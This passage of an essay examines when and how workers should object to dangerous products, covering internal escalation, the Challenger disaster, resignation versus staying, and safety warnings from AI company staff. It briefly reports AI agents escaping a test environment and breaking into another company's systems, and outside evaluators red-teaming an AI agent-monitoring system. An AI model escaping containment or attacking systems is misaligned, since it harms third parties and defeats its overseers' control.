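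So far the engineer has had only one chance to object. Most real objectors can try again, as the callers to the British advice line did, and this changes the result more than any plausible change to the numbers in the table. Suppose she objects before launch and, if the company refuses, objects again after the first fire. A company that has refused once is probably more stubborn than average, so her chance of success the second time should be somewhat lower than 0.5. If every company that would have listened before launch would also have listened after the fire, that chance is about 0.41. The two attempts together then prevent 195 injuries on average, compared with 150 if she waits until after the fire to object.

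The early attempt can also strengthen the later one. A memo dated before the launch shows that she spoke up at the time, that she identified the fault without hindsight, and that managers knew about it. If the memo raises her chance of success after the fire from 0.41 to 0.6, the two attempts prevent 243 injuries. In a real case, David Lochridge's inspection report on the *Titan* submersible did not persuade OceanGate, but investigators could read it after the vessel imploded.

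An early objection can also weaken a later one. The company may fire her, cutting her off from new evidence, or colleagues may decide that she complains about everything. Nieberle and Fladerer raise the possibility that managers respond less well to people who speak up often, and think Parke's results give it some initial support. In the example, staying silent until the fire is better only if objecting early would push her later chance of success below about 0.24, less than half of what it would be if she waited. Retaliation could lower it that far, but a short, factual memo to her manager probably wouldn't, at least if the company tolerates such memos.

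The calculation leaves out the harm to the engineer from objecting. It also assumes that she is right about the cells, so it doesn't account for Tripp's point about false alarms.

### The risks of waiting

Waiting for a better moment is easy to confuse with being afraid to speak, even for the person waiting. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan argue that whether employees speak up depends more on whether they expect to have an impact, while silence is more closely tied to psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without being punished. Vandekerckhove, writing about employee silence more generally, names both fear and futility as barriers. If fear explains much of the silence, many workers who believe they are waiting for evidence would still not speak when it arrived.

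Parke is also the lead author of the research on strategic silence, and the two sets of findings are compatible, because some employees hold back to prepare and others hold back out of fear. A worker can check which she is doing by writing down in advance what she is waiting for and by when. If she planned to wait for the March test results, and they are bad but she finds a reason to wait until June, fear is probably part of the reason.

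The worked example also assumes that the first incident is small, which is not true of every product. A battery fire may burn down one house, but the first fatal failure of a submersible is likely to kill everyone on board. With the figures in the table, waiting for the first incident is no better than objecting before launch if there is at least a 40 per cent chance that this incident does all the damage, even if the engineer gets only one attempt. Smaller signs may come first, such as the crack that a pilot found in *Titan*'s first hull in 2019, and a worker who insists on waiting can at least wait for one of those instead of an injury.

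An engineer who waits also bears some responsibility for the people hurt in the meantime. In the example, the share of harm that anyone could still avoid falls from 0.6 before launch to 0.3 after the first fire, so 300 injuries become unavoidable while she waits. Her responsibility is much smaller than her managers', because she did not design the cells or approve the sale, and an objection before launch would probably have failed. But she chose to withhold information that might have prevented some of those injuries.

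She could reply that waiting prevents more injuries overall, and the figures in the table support this if she can make only one attempt. The first family whose house burns down would not be satisfied with that answer, because they might have left the battery unplugged if somebody had told them. The argument also fails if she could have sent a memo before launch and spoken again later, because she would have had the same better chance after the fire without staying silent before it. Daniel Ellsberg never claimed that his years of delay had made his documents more useful.

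The argument for waiting is most convincing when speaking now would destroy the opportunity a worker is waiting for, such as when the company would fire her before she could finish a decisive test. Even then, it justifies waiting only until the test is finished. The argument is weakest when she already has the evidence and is waiting for a larger audience, because other people bear the risk in the meantime.

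## The case for using internal channels first

A worker with enough evidence to object still has to choose whom to tell. Business ethics has traditionally advised starting with a manager, working upwards, and going outside the company only if the people inside fail to act. This order suits early objections, because managers can change a design long before outsiders hear of it. Defenders and critics of this approach mostly disagree about how long a worker should keep trying inside the company and how much she must be able to prove before going outside it.

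### De George's conditions and Bok's reasons

The best-known version of this case comes from the American philosopher Richard De George, who developed it in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire in a rear-end collision. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes his rule of thumb that engineers may go public about a product's safety if the product will do "serious and considerable" harm, they have told their superiors, and, after getting no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

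Going public becomes a duty only if the engineer also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the company is wrong, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. CIO Wiki requires likely success because colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly, and nobody has to make a huge personal sacrifice for other people's benefit, let alone a futile one. So an engineer with a strong suspicion but no documents is allowed to go public after trying the board, but does nothing wrong by keeping quiet.

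The philosopher Sissela Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, treats the decision to blow the whistle as a conflict between public and private good. Whistleblowers accuse particular people and break with colleagues who trusted them, so she thinks they owe those colleagues a chance to put things right first. Going public straight away also wastes the public's time if a quieter warning would have worked. But she allows exceptions when there is no time for the usual channels, when they don't fit the problem, or when the organisation would use the warning to silence the whistleblower.

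Using internal channels first also has practical advantages that don't depend on loyalty. The worker may be wrong, and the people most able to show her why are usually her colleagues. If she is right, they can also fix the product fastest.

### Too much proof, too much delay

The standard criticism is that workers who object to a dangerous product often can't gather this much proof or wait this long. An engineer may see only a small part of the company's test results, and people may be using the product while she works her way up to the board. The conditions for a duty to go public can even exclude each other. As in Collingridge's dilemma, evidence that would convince an impartial observer often arrives with the first accident, when it is too late for publicity to prevent it.

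The complaint about proof rests partly on a misreading of De George. He requires documents for going public to be a duty, but not for it to be permissible, and he requires no proof before an engineer talks to a manager. The complaint about delay is fairer to his original wording, but a later version, given in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, relaxes the requirement. In that version, a worker need only have used as many internal procedures "as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable". She also needs only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

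The relaxed rule is more sensible but gives less guidance, because the worker has to decide how much delay is reasonable. She is probably the person most convinced of the danger. The company, which thinks the danger is small, will nearly always say she should have waited longer.

The philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty to disclose on the firm's wrongdoing instead of the harm it causes. He argues that workers should disclose a serious wrong to avoid being complicit in it, whether or not disclosure prevents anything. This explains better than a harm-based view why someone should blow the whistle after the damage is done, as many do. It is harder to apply to an engineer who thinks that honest colleagues have made a dangerous mistake, since it is not obvious that anyone has done wrong.

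### The escalation ladder

A hypothetical case illustrates internal escalation. A tester at an AI company finds that a new model, due for release in six weeks, will write working malware for anyone who says they need it for a class.

A technology worker who finds a worrying result can take it to her manager first. The manager can explain the result, assign somebody to fix the problem or take it to people with more authority, possibly on the same day. But the manager may also be responsible for meeting the launch date.

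The company's safety team has the expertise to repeat the test with hundreds of differently worded requests, which might take a week or two. The result would be a measured failure rate instead of one person's worry, and that will help at every later step. The team's weakness is that it may report to the same executive as the product team.

A compliance department or hotline adds a formal record and some distance from the product. It probably can't judge the malware, so it has to find somebody who can, and the investigation may take months. European Union law gives employers about three months to tell whoever made the report what action they have taken. Hotlines usually promise confidentiality, but Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out that most people who use such channels have already told a manager, who can guess where the report came from.

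Within the company, only the board can overrule the chief executive. But if it meets once a quarter, the model may be on sale before the directors discuss it. They also depend on management for most of their information.

A regulator is even more independent and may have the power to demand documents or stop a sale. But it may be slow, or the wrong agency, as David Lochridge found when he complained about OceanGate.

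Going public puts pressure on everybody else, and it is the one step the tester can't undo. Posting online takes minutes, but being taken seriously can take far longer. According to *Don't blow the whistle!*, Edward Snowden, who exposed American surveillance programmes, chose his journalists carefully and spent months convincing them.

These steps would easily take longer than the six weeks if the tester took them one at a time. She can save time by telling her manager and the safety team together, and by deciding in advance when to move on. If nobody has tried to reproduce her result within a week, she writes to compliance and asks the board's safety committee to delay the launch. This still gives everyone she tells a chance to act, which is what Bok mainly wants, without letting any of them use up all the time.

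### What happens to internal reports

Most workers raise a concern inside their organisation first. In the 868 cases from the British advice line, 52 per cent of workers first told a line manager and another 22 per cent went to higher management. Workers made 1,516 attempts to raise their concerns, and 81 per cent of these were internal. In 93 cases the last known attempt was to a regulator, but the worker had gone there directly in only 18 of them.

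The advisers' notes often included what the caller thought had happened as a result. Most often, the caller thought nobody had done anything. The table counts a case as a success if the caller had confidence in an investigation or said the wrongdoing had stopped.

| Who heard the concern | Successful first attempts | Successful second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
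| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Formal grievance procedure | 8% of 26 | 13% of 23 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body, such as a professional association | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |

Overall, 16 per cent of first attempts and 25 per cent of second attempts succeeded. The improvement comes from callers moving to more independent listeners. If the second attempts had gone to the same mix of listeners as the first, and each kind of listener had responded at its second-attempt rate, only 16 per cent of them would have succeeded, so simply asking again seems to have achieved little.

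Earlier internal attempts may still help at the next step. The share of callers who said a regulator had done nothing fell from 42 per cent on first attempts to 28 per cent on third attempts. For other outside bodies, the share rose from 29 to 45 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 11 to 32 people, so these figures are weak evidence of a trend.

The figures probably make internal reporting look worse than it is, because people whose manager fixed the problem had little reason to ring an advice line. Callers who went to a regulator may also have had stronger cases. Few callers worked in fields close to AI, with 29 per cent in health and care and about 1 per cent in science and technology. Other research that Vandekerckhove and Phillips review has mixed results. A study of 33 legal cases found that outside reports were better at triggering investigations, partly because internal whistleblowers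 often complained to the very managers involved in the wrongdoing. Three field studies of American federal employees and North American auditors found no significant difference. The advice line, now called Protect, says that more callers in 2025 said their employer had begun investigating, though it describes the pace of change as slow.

Brian Martin, who wrote *Don't blow the whistle!*, thinks internal reporting is often a mistake because it warns the wrongdoers, who can then destroy evidence and attack the person who spoke. He has talked with hundreds of whistleblowers since the 1990s, and reports that in nearly every case where a disclosure led to change, the crucial factor was publicity, in the media or throughout the organisation. For example, Richard Boyle told his managers and then an ombudsman about the Australian Tax Office's harsh methods of collecting debts. Nothing happened until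 he went to the media, after which the office changed its methods and prosecuted him.

Martin admits that his sample has the same bias as the advice line's. His argument also concerns serious problems that implicate senior managers. A manager who has knowingly cheated will use a warning to hide the evidence, but one who has overlooked a fault has much less to hide, and a worker often can't tell in advance which kind of manager she has.

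Tom Devine, an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers, draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar cases. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca, he said that internal reporting has to be safe because almost all employees go to their boss first. If a company punishes them for it, he said, their colleagues hear about it and keep quiet. Internal reporting often wasn't safe for callers to the advice line. Of the 331 who described management's response to their first attempt, 29 per cent said they had lost their job and 7 per cent said they had received support.

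Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, reached a more encouraging result with far more data. They analysed nearly two million reports, mostly from employees, made through the internal reporting systems of over 1,000 American public companies. NAVEX Global, which runs such systems, supplied the data. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower.

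The two researchers summarised an earlier version of their study, covering more than 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They measured how actively each company used its internal reporting system, partly by counting reports. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical company and one more active than five in six others, was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9 per cent less paid in settlements the next year. Over three years the figures were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The researchers found no sign that companies with more active systems had more reports made to regulators.

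This correlation has more than one possible explanation. The number of problems at a company doesn't explain it, because companies with more problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits. Good management is harder to rule out. Companies that used their systems actively were also more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less. A well-run company may encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. The researchers' statistical controls account for some of these differences, but a better test would be to promote the hotline at randomly chosen sites and compare their outcomes with those at other sites.

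Fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean safer products, either. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. A company that hears about a complaint early can avoid a lawsuit by fixing the cause or by pacifying the person who complained. The study is therefore a good reason for executives to welcome reports, but it provides much less evidence about whether an engineer's report will change a product.

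### Challenger

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* allows an unusually direct comparison of early and late objections, because one engineer warned the same employer of much the same danger six months before the launch and again the night before.

Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and hot gas had eroded some of the rings in boosters recovered from earlier flights. On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem.

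The memo had some effect. Thiokol formed a task force in August, and that month its engineers and NASA staff briefed NASA headquarters on the erosion. But by October, task force members were complaining that they couldn't get the help they needed. NASA flew five more shuttle missions, and all returned safely, which may have made the warning seem less urgent.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site. On a conference call with NASA, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that cold would stop the rings from sealing properly. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers attacked the reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked privately for about half an hour, and withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The next day a joint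 in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The July warning left plenty of time to act but set no deadline, so managers could agree with it, set up a task force and give it too few resources without ever refusing anything. In January the engineers asked for one specific decision, and they briefly succeeded when Thiokol formally advised against the launch. The forecast had given them a more specific argument than the July memo's, which was about erosion in general, but they had only a few hours and thin data to defend it. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers were expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove it safe.

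Both warnings also ran into trouble on their way up the management chain. Telling someone more senior helps only if that person understands how urgent the warning is. The NASA officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument on the telephone, and the presidential commission that investigated the disaster thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. That might be true, but headquarters had heard about the erosion in August and let the flights continue, even though the commission thought that briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

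De George's original wording did not yet permit Boisjoly to go public, because he hadn't tried Thiokol's board. The relaxed wording would have permitted it, as there was no time to go to the board that night. But it would hardly have obliged him to, because his evidence had just failed to persuade his own managers and a late call to a newspaper probably wouldn't have stopped a launch the next morning. A direct call to the officials in charge of the launch had a much better chance of stopping it, and would have skipped several steps while staying within the shuttle programme.

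### Channels at AI companies

Some frontier AI companies have put some of the steps for raising concerns internally in writing. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. That same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The revision promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of those rules to a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a separate route to board members for reports about that officer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

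Anthropic's channel is useful to a researcher who thinks the company has skipped a required test, but much less useful to one who thinks the required tests are too weak, because in that case nobody has broken a rule. Quarterly reports to directors are also better suited to a company that makes boosters than to one that releases a new model every few months.

Staff could also raise concerns with independent outsiders who have access to the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, but may also censor themselves when a reviewer is present. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go further and propose giving evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems,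 staff and documents. This access would usually be on site and preferably continuous.

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In March 2026 one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators.

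Anthropic's quick repair is a good result for internal reporting, but the problem was a bug, and fixing it presumably required little of the company. METR's public report describes no formal route for escalating the problem if Anthropic had refused to fix it. Charnock and colleagues want companies to agree on such a route in advance. Evaluators would report to a named senior employee accountable for the company's response, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases they would go to a government agency.

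Each step makes up for a weakness in the one before. The senior employee may have reasons to play down a bad finding, or too little authority to act on it. The board can compel action, but only if it is independent enough to want to. An agency can investigate if both fail, but companies may refuse to host evaluators who might report them to the government. Under the proposal, companies would therefore start with the first two steps and work towards adding the third.

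The proposal also makes publicity a scheduled event instead of the last step of escalation. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it. Evaluators would not have to exhaust internal channels before telling the public, and managers would know from the start that an unresolved problem would appear in the next report. Existing arrangements are weaker. In the investigation at OpenAI, the company could remove any non-public information other than an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

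## Staying in the company to argue, or leaving to speak

A worker who has objected inside the company and lost can keep arguing, or can resign and tell the public why. Hirschman called these voice and exit. Someone who stays can still resign later, but someone who has resigned in protest can rarely go back, which is a reason to try staying first. However, the worker may keep putting off the resignation until it can no longer affect anything.

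### What staying offers

An employee sees test results before customers do, and she knows what managers plan to launch and what worries them. If she leaves, much of what she knows about the company's models will be out of date within a year. She also gives up her say in small decisions that outsiders never hear about, such as how many times to repeat a test or whether a safety report mentions a bad result.

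American lawyers and officials argued about the value of this kind of influence after the 2016 presidential election, when many of them expected the new administration to break the law. Clark (2021) reviews their advice in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*. Some commentators thought responsible people had a duty to serve, because illegal policies would need obedient officials to carry them out. Others warned that anyone who joined would end up making excuses for the administration. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, at first advised conservatives to join and keep a signed, undated letter of resignation in their desks, but he withdrew the advice five days later.

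Clark takes two terms from the legal scholar David Luban. A "desk perpetrator" sets wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers in an office, while a "desk mitigator" uses a similar post to soften bad policies. Mitigation is possible only where employees have some discretion. A researcher is in a position to mitigate if she can insist on another week of testing, but not if nobody reads her report until after the launch, however good her intentions.

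Many dissenters also stay because they fear that someone less careful would replace them. The history of OpenAI's safety teams supports this fear only in part, because the larger problem there seems to have been that posts disappeared or stayed empty. The company's "superalignment" team worked on controlling AI more capable than people. In May 2024 its two leaders resigned, and the company dissolved the team. A former researcher told Fortune (2024) that by August, departures had reduced the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI from about 30 to about 16.

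Staying did not reliably protect a team either. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 while the team's leader, Josh Achiam, was still at the company, and he became "chief futurist". When the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left later that year, two colleagues who had led alignment or safety work took over his responsibilities, one of them temporarily. Nothing about that handover suggests that they care less about safety.

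### What leaving adds

A former employee can publish an essay without a manager's approval and without worrying about her next performance review. Confidentiality agreements may still limit what she can reveal, but she can say what she thinks of the company.

Resigning can also make a warning more believable, since few people would give up a good job over a warning they didn't believe. The sacrifice is smaller for people who leave with savings, vested shares and another job lined up. Even a large sacrifice shows only that the person believes the warning, which may still be wrong.

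Leaving also ends the worker's contribution to the product, but the effect depends on the job. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, so by resigning he stopped doing the work he objected to. A safety researcher who resigns stops doing work meant to make the models safer, though she may feel that she was also helping a reckless launch look responsible. Daniel Drezner, one of the commentators Clark reviews, similarly called serving in the administration a "legitimizing act".

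The company can probably hire somebody else in either case, but people also resign for reasons other than influence. Clark found that more than a hundred officials resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. In their letters and articles, they said they wanted to avoid taking part in abuses or to distance themselves from them, or that they had concluded staying was futile. A resignation can achieve the first two aims even if the policy doesn't change.

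Timing matters for anyone who wants to have influence by leaving. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, whom Clark also quotes, argued that resigning over a specific illegal order is far more powerful than resigning in expectation of such orders. After a resignation over a specific order, the public can see exactly what the official refused to do.

A threat to resign may be even more powerful, as Hirschman's account predicts. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told reporters he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him, and the White House quickly backed down.

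Few engineers are as hard to replace as a secretary of state, but they can threaten to leave together. Clark thinks the power of concerted action is clearest when powerful officials jointly threaten to resign. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within days. They weren't objecting to a dangerous product, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat easy to carry out. A handful of safety researchers would have much less leverage, particularly if they left one at a time.

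### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and saw colleagues with serious doubts about the Vietnam War stay in office for years while the war grew. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an essay for The Atlantic, Thomson (1968) blamed this partly on what he called the "effectiveness" trap.

Thomson describes an official's effectiveness as a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections. Opposing a policy the president favours uses some of it up, so the official keeps quiet to stay effective on later issues. When the next issue comes up, he keeps quiet again for the same reason. He also rules out resigning, because he would lose all his influence at once. Thomson saw this even in rich and famous men whose place in history was secure but who feared losing their connection with power.

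Officials who did speak up risked what Thomson called "the domestication of dissenters". Once George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. From time to time they asked him to make his case, and then continued to escalate. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, and the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing.

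Thomson also describes how the administration used its doubters to calm critics outside the government. One colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to its title. Staying did not guarantee access to information either, because senior generalists increasingly excluded the experts as an issue became more sensitive.

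The trap is worse because decision-makers can become harder to persuade while an official waits to gain influence. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that the stake grows with each related decision. Somebody might have talked a self-confident man out of the policy early on, but to change his mind later, he would have had to admit that a whole series of his decisions had been wrong.

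Thomson's essay is one participant's account of a policy he had come to oppose, so it can't show how often silence is a mistake. He concedes that the situation might have worsened faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. Some patience is also sensible.

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company considers the next two launches equally dangerous. If she objects only to the second, she has a 30 per cent chance of changing it. If she objects to both, she has a 10 per cent chance of changing the first, but annoying her managers reduces her chance of changing the second to 15 per cent. Waiting is the better plan because it changes 0.30 launches on average, compared with 0.25 if she objects to both.

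But that holds only if she does object to the second launch. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she will, waiting changes only 0.18 launches on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if she is at least 83 per cent likely to object. Someone in the effectiveness trap values the 30 per cent chance of changing the launch while becoming less and less likely to use it.

Her past behavior is the best guide to whether she will speak next time. If she has been at the company for three years and can't name a decision that she openly opposed, she is probably in the trap. But Ball would have passed that test easily, so she should also ask whether any decision has turned out differently because of her. If managers always listen politely and never change anything, she has little influence to save.

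### When American officials resigned in protest

Thomson thought American officials were especially reluctant to resign in protest because they would have no position from which to keep arguing. A British minister who resigns can keep a seat in parliament, but an American cabinet member has no seat in Congress.

Public protests by departing senior officials have been rare in the United States, and Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tried to explain why in *Resignation in Protest* (1975). According to *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (Davis, 2017), they reviewed cases from across the twentieth century, including officials who resigned in protest and others who disagreed profoundly but kept silent out of loyalty to the team or concern for their careers. They concluded that protesters would probably meet with "ostracism, rather than respectability", and they too thought Britain handled dissent better.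 They wanted the public to make protest less damaging to dissenters by respecting them and judging what they said on its merits.

Davis, a law professor, draws a bleaker lesson from the book. Since the culture punishes public protest, he advises officials to argue in private and accept being fired for it, or to leave quietly with a bland excuse. Anthony Lake's career fits this advice. According to The Intercept (2017), Lake and three other aides left the staff of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970 without publicising their reasons. Lake became national security adviser himself in 1993.

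Officials who protested in public have often had little effect. Downes, in *Resign or Remain*, writes that nothing changed when three American diplomats resigned over the Iraq war in 2003, or when Matthew Hoh resigned over Afghanistan in 2009. But officials who stayed and objected formally didn't do much better. After another official, Josh Paul, resigned in October 2023, the secretary of state said he had received at least three messages through the official dissent channel criticising policy on the Israel-Hamas war. He claimed to be listening, but the messages didn't change the policy either.

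Public resignation may be becoming more normal. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, an analysis by the American watchdog group CREW, counted 72 officials who publicly resigned in protest in the months after January 2025. Their superiors had asked them to do things they believed were illegal or would violate their oath of office. A dissenter is harder to ostracise when dozens of others have done the same, though future administrations will decide whether to rehire them.

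In *Resign in Protest?*, Feaver (2017) argues that protest resignations do more harm than good, at least when military officers resign. He says officers can already give advice within the chain of command, and that the country would almost never benefit if they provoked a crisis with civilian leaders to publicize a disagreement. Much of this argument depends on the special danger of generals putting pressure on a government. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may embarrass its chief executive, but doesn't threaten civilian control of the military.

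Weisband and Franck's finding about ostracism also applies less strongly to engineers. A former official who wants another senior government job may have to wait for a new president, whereas an engineer can apply to a competitor the same week or start a company. OpenAI employees with safety concerns left to found Anthropic, as reported in Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. But a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few possible employers, and they may all be wary of someone who has publicly criticised a previous employer. Founding a new company can also intensify the competition that worried its founders, and Coxon's main complaint about Anthropic was that it was racing despite understanding the danger.

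### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson had the kind of access that is supposed to make staying worthwhile. The Indian Express reports that he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its rules for managing severe risks from its models (the preparedness framework), and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, and The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October.

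Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought AI had become too dangerous for trial and error, and cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not cause a disaster.

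Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him on the two changes he considered urgent. He said AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before they create systems significantly more capable than today's, they need new science to ensure those systems will make safe choices when nobody is looking.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said he should have stayed to fight to fundamentally change the company's thinking, but the pace of work made this nearly impossible. In Luban's terms, he had too little room to manoeuvre. Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every three or four months. Someone who has to finish a safety report that often has little time to persuade colleagues to work differently. A report published with a launch also comes rather late to change the product.

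OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models. A spokesperson added that the company would "pause training or hold back models" when it needed to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI held back a model that same week, shelving the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests.

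The cancelled launch is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, which strengthens the case for staying to run them. But it doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about the company's culture. He wanted enough planning and redundancy that OpenAI would not depend on catching a dangerous model so late. One cancelled launch is about as consistent with his description of a company sprinting between launches as it is with OpenAI's defence.

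Robinson's resignation had a weakness by Wittes's standard, because he was not refusing a particular order. A company can respond to criticism of its culture by agreeing with much of it and listing improvements, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the culture has changed. Roger Boisjoly's first memo about the shuttle's booster seals had a similar problem, since he asked for a team and got one.

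Robinson also admitted that resigning from OpenAI with a warning had become "something of a cliché". Each new resignation is probably less newsworthy than the one before, but it can still add to the evidence, because a regulator deciding whether to believe the warnings should find a dozen experienced people more persuasive than one.

### Public criticism from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised the AI industry in public without resigning. Both led safety research teams at Anthropic in September 2026. That month, Coxon announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

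In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) describes how Hubinger and Marks responded. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that AI developers kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said more senior employees tended to be more worried.

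Hubinger and Marks also defended Anthropic or their own decision to work there. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Hubinger saying that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. Marks said he did safety research there because he hoped it would reduce the chance of extinction, which is the desk mitigator's reason for staying.

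Hubinger's and Marks's jobs made the warning more credible. Several researchers had already resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, and Nolan considers the agreement of current staff the new element. Scripps News reports that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior, endorsed it. It is harder to dismiss a former employee as bitter or badly informed when the head of a research team at the same company agrees. Coxon's resignation also gave Hubinger and Marks something to confirm, which is probably easier than starting a public argument with their employer.

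Several things made it possible for Hubinger and Marks to speak and stay. They offered opinions and estimates, which did not require publishing confidential documents. OpenAI, by contrast, recently dismissed three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to Mint. Hubinger and Marks were also senior specialists whom Anthropic would have found expensive to replace. And they were far from alone, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow AI development.

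Their views were also fairly close to their employer's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly warned about the dangers of the race and has called for the industry to slow down. An employee who says much the same as the chief executive takes less risk than one who contradicts him.

Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, but readers don't always separate an employee's views from the company's. Financial Express later attributed the estimate of more than 10 per cent to Anthropic, although it was Hubinger's own. A company that lets its staff speak freely has to accept that some people will treat their opinions as its official position.

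When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post by Hubinger. In it, he said that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its own risk report but found little chance of current AI gaining that kind of power. Thomson's White House also relied on doubters to reassure outsiders, but Thomson was writing a pamphlet whose title he wanted to question, whereas Hubinger was giving his own opinion. Still, an employee whose criticism becomes part of the company's public relations should check that it also affects the company's decisions.

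Speaking publicly while in post can also get someone fired. In January 2017 Sally Yates, the acting US attorney general, made public a memo opposing President Trump's travel ban, and he dismissed her. Davis assumes she knew this would happen. He points out that she issued the memo as acting attorney general, which she could not have done with a statement after resigning. The administration told diplomats who had dissented from the same order to get on the "one team" or quit.

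Anthropic's tolerance looks good by comparison, especially as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and talk of human extinction might put off investors. But the company could also benefit from the criticism, because a reputation for honesty helps it recruit researchers who are worried about AI. Hubinger and Marks also mostly criticised an industry-wide race that Anthropic says it would like to slow down. Its tolerance would be more impressive if an employee publicly opposed a particular Anthropic launch after the date was set and while customers were waiting, and kept both the job and a say in the next launch.

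## Similar warnings from AI staff in 2024 and 2026

Jacob Coxon was at least the fourth researcher since 2024 to leave a leading AI company and warn the public about its work, and far more people saw his warning than any of the others. Because the warnings were similar but came at different times, comparing them is probably the best available test of how much timing matters in the AI industry. The speakers, their wording and the technology also changed, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of timing.

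### Five warnings

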